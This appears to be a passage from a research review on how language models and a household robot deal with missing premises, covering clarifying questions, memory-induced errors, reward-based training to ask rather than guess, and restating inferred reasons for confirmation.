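A model could avoid some questions by using what a person has already told it. In a follow-up to the apartment and scheduling tasks, Astra had to ask a question or propose a change, then choose a final action after receiving the answer. It completed 99% of 540 tasks. A private premise is therefore easy to use when the person has just stated it and it clearly applies.

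Models have had more trouble remembering preferences from earlier in a conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) reports that, without special prompting, models often answered as if the user had never mentioned the preference. Prompts designed to help them follow preferences also led them to invent preferences. The models tested were older ones, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

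A memory can also supply the wrong premise. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a model has a stored note that the user likes a lively home full of people, and the user asks what to buy for a moody cat. The note made irrelevant words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more probable in the answer. Similarly, a robot that remembered the parent's worry about burns might apply it to a request that was about noise.

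### Asking, restating and testing

Asking has the most supporting evidence, but a general instruction to check for missing information may not be enough. Madiraju told one small model to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory questions.

Training seems to work better. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models on maths and logic problems with a premise removed. The reward depended on how the model responded:

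| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the missing premise silently | −1.0 |

Tong and colleagues then scored how well Qwen3-8B responded to 274 new problems with missing premises. Ordinary training on answerable problems had lowered its score from 22.8 to 8.7, which supports Su and Cardie's suggestion that models fail to ask because their training rewards answers. The new training raised the score to 51.7, while a method that relied on prompting alone reached 9.6. But the new training also lowered the model's score on a standard test of school maths from 93.9% to 91.5%.

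However, a model trained only to reply "I don't know" scored 48.7, so much of the gain came from learning to withhold answers. The training and the test also used the same categories of response. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar improvement in another setting, where a trained agent asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases.

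These systems mostly learned to ask *what* the user wanted. Asking *why* should be more useful for a robot that has to generalize, because a reason like "the whistle would wake her" also applies to blenders and vacuum cleaners. Instructo-Soar asked when it failed to derive an explanation. A language model rarely encounters that failure, so its designers have to give it another trigger for asking, such as two interpretations that favour different actions.

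The robot could also restate the reason it has inferred and ask the parent to confirm it, though there is less evidence for this approach. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a research tool that shows people what a model has inferred about them from their ChatGPT histories. Some wanted to correct these inferences, and others wanted to stop the model from making or sharing them. The study did not test whether correcting an inference improves what the model does later.

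The robot should mention the reason as well as the action, since the parent would agree with "I'll bring the flask" under either reading. Even then, a busy parent might accept "so that nobody gets burned" because avoiding burns is also a good reason.

The speaker is less likely to agree with a wrong reading by accident if the robot offers a choice for which the readings imply different answers. For example, it could ask, "If you wanted soup, would you rather I used the machine or the pan?" The evidence for this remedy is also indirect, and comes from the earlier calculation about the soup and the work on algebra tutoring.

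To find such a choice, the robot could give several language models the same request and look for situations where they would act differently. *CLAIM* (2026) notes that models tend to give similar answers to clear requests and very different answers to ambiguous ones. But agreement does not prove that a request is clear. All four models in the study by Hosseini and colleagues made the same unsupported assumption about bundles, so comparing them would not have exposed it.

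A test case may help even if no model produces the right reading. If the robot has considered only burns and the parent chooses the pan, the robot's prediction fails. The robot can then notice that it has missed something, and it has a reason to ask why.
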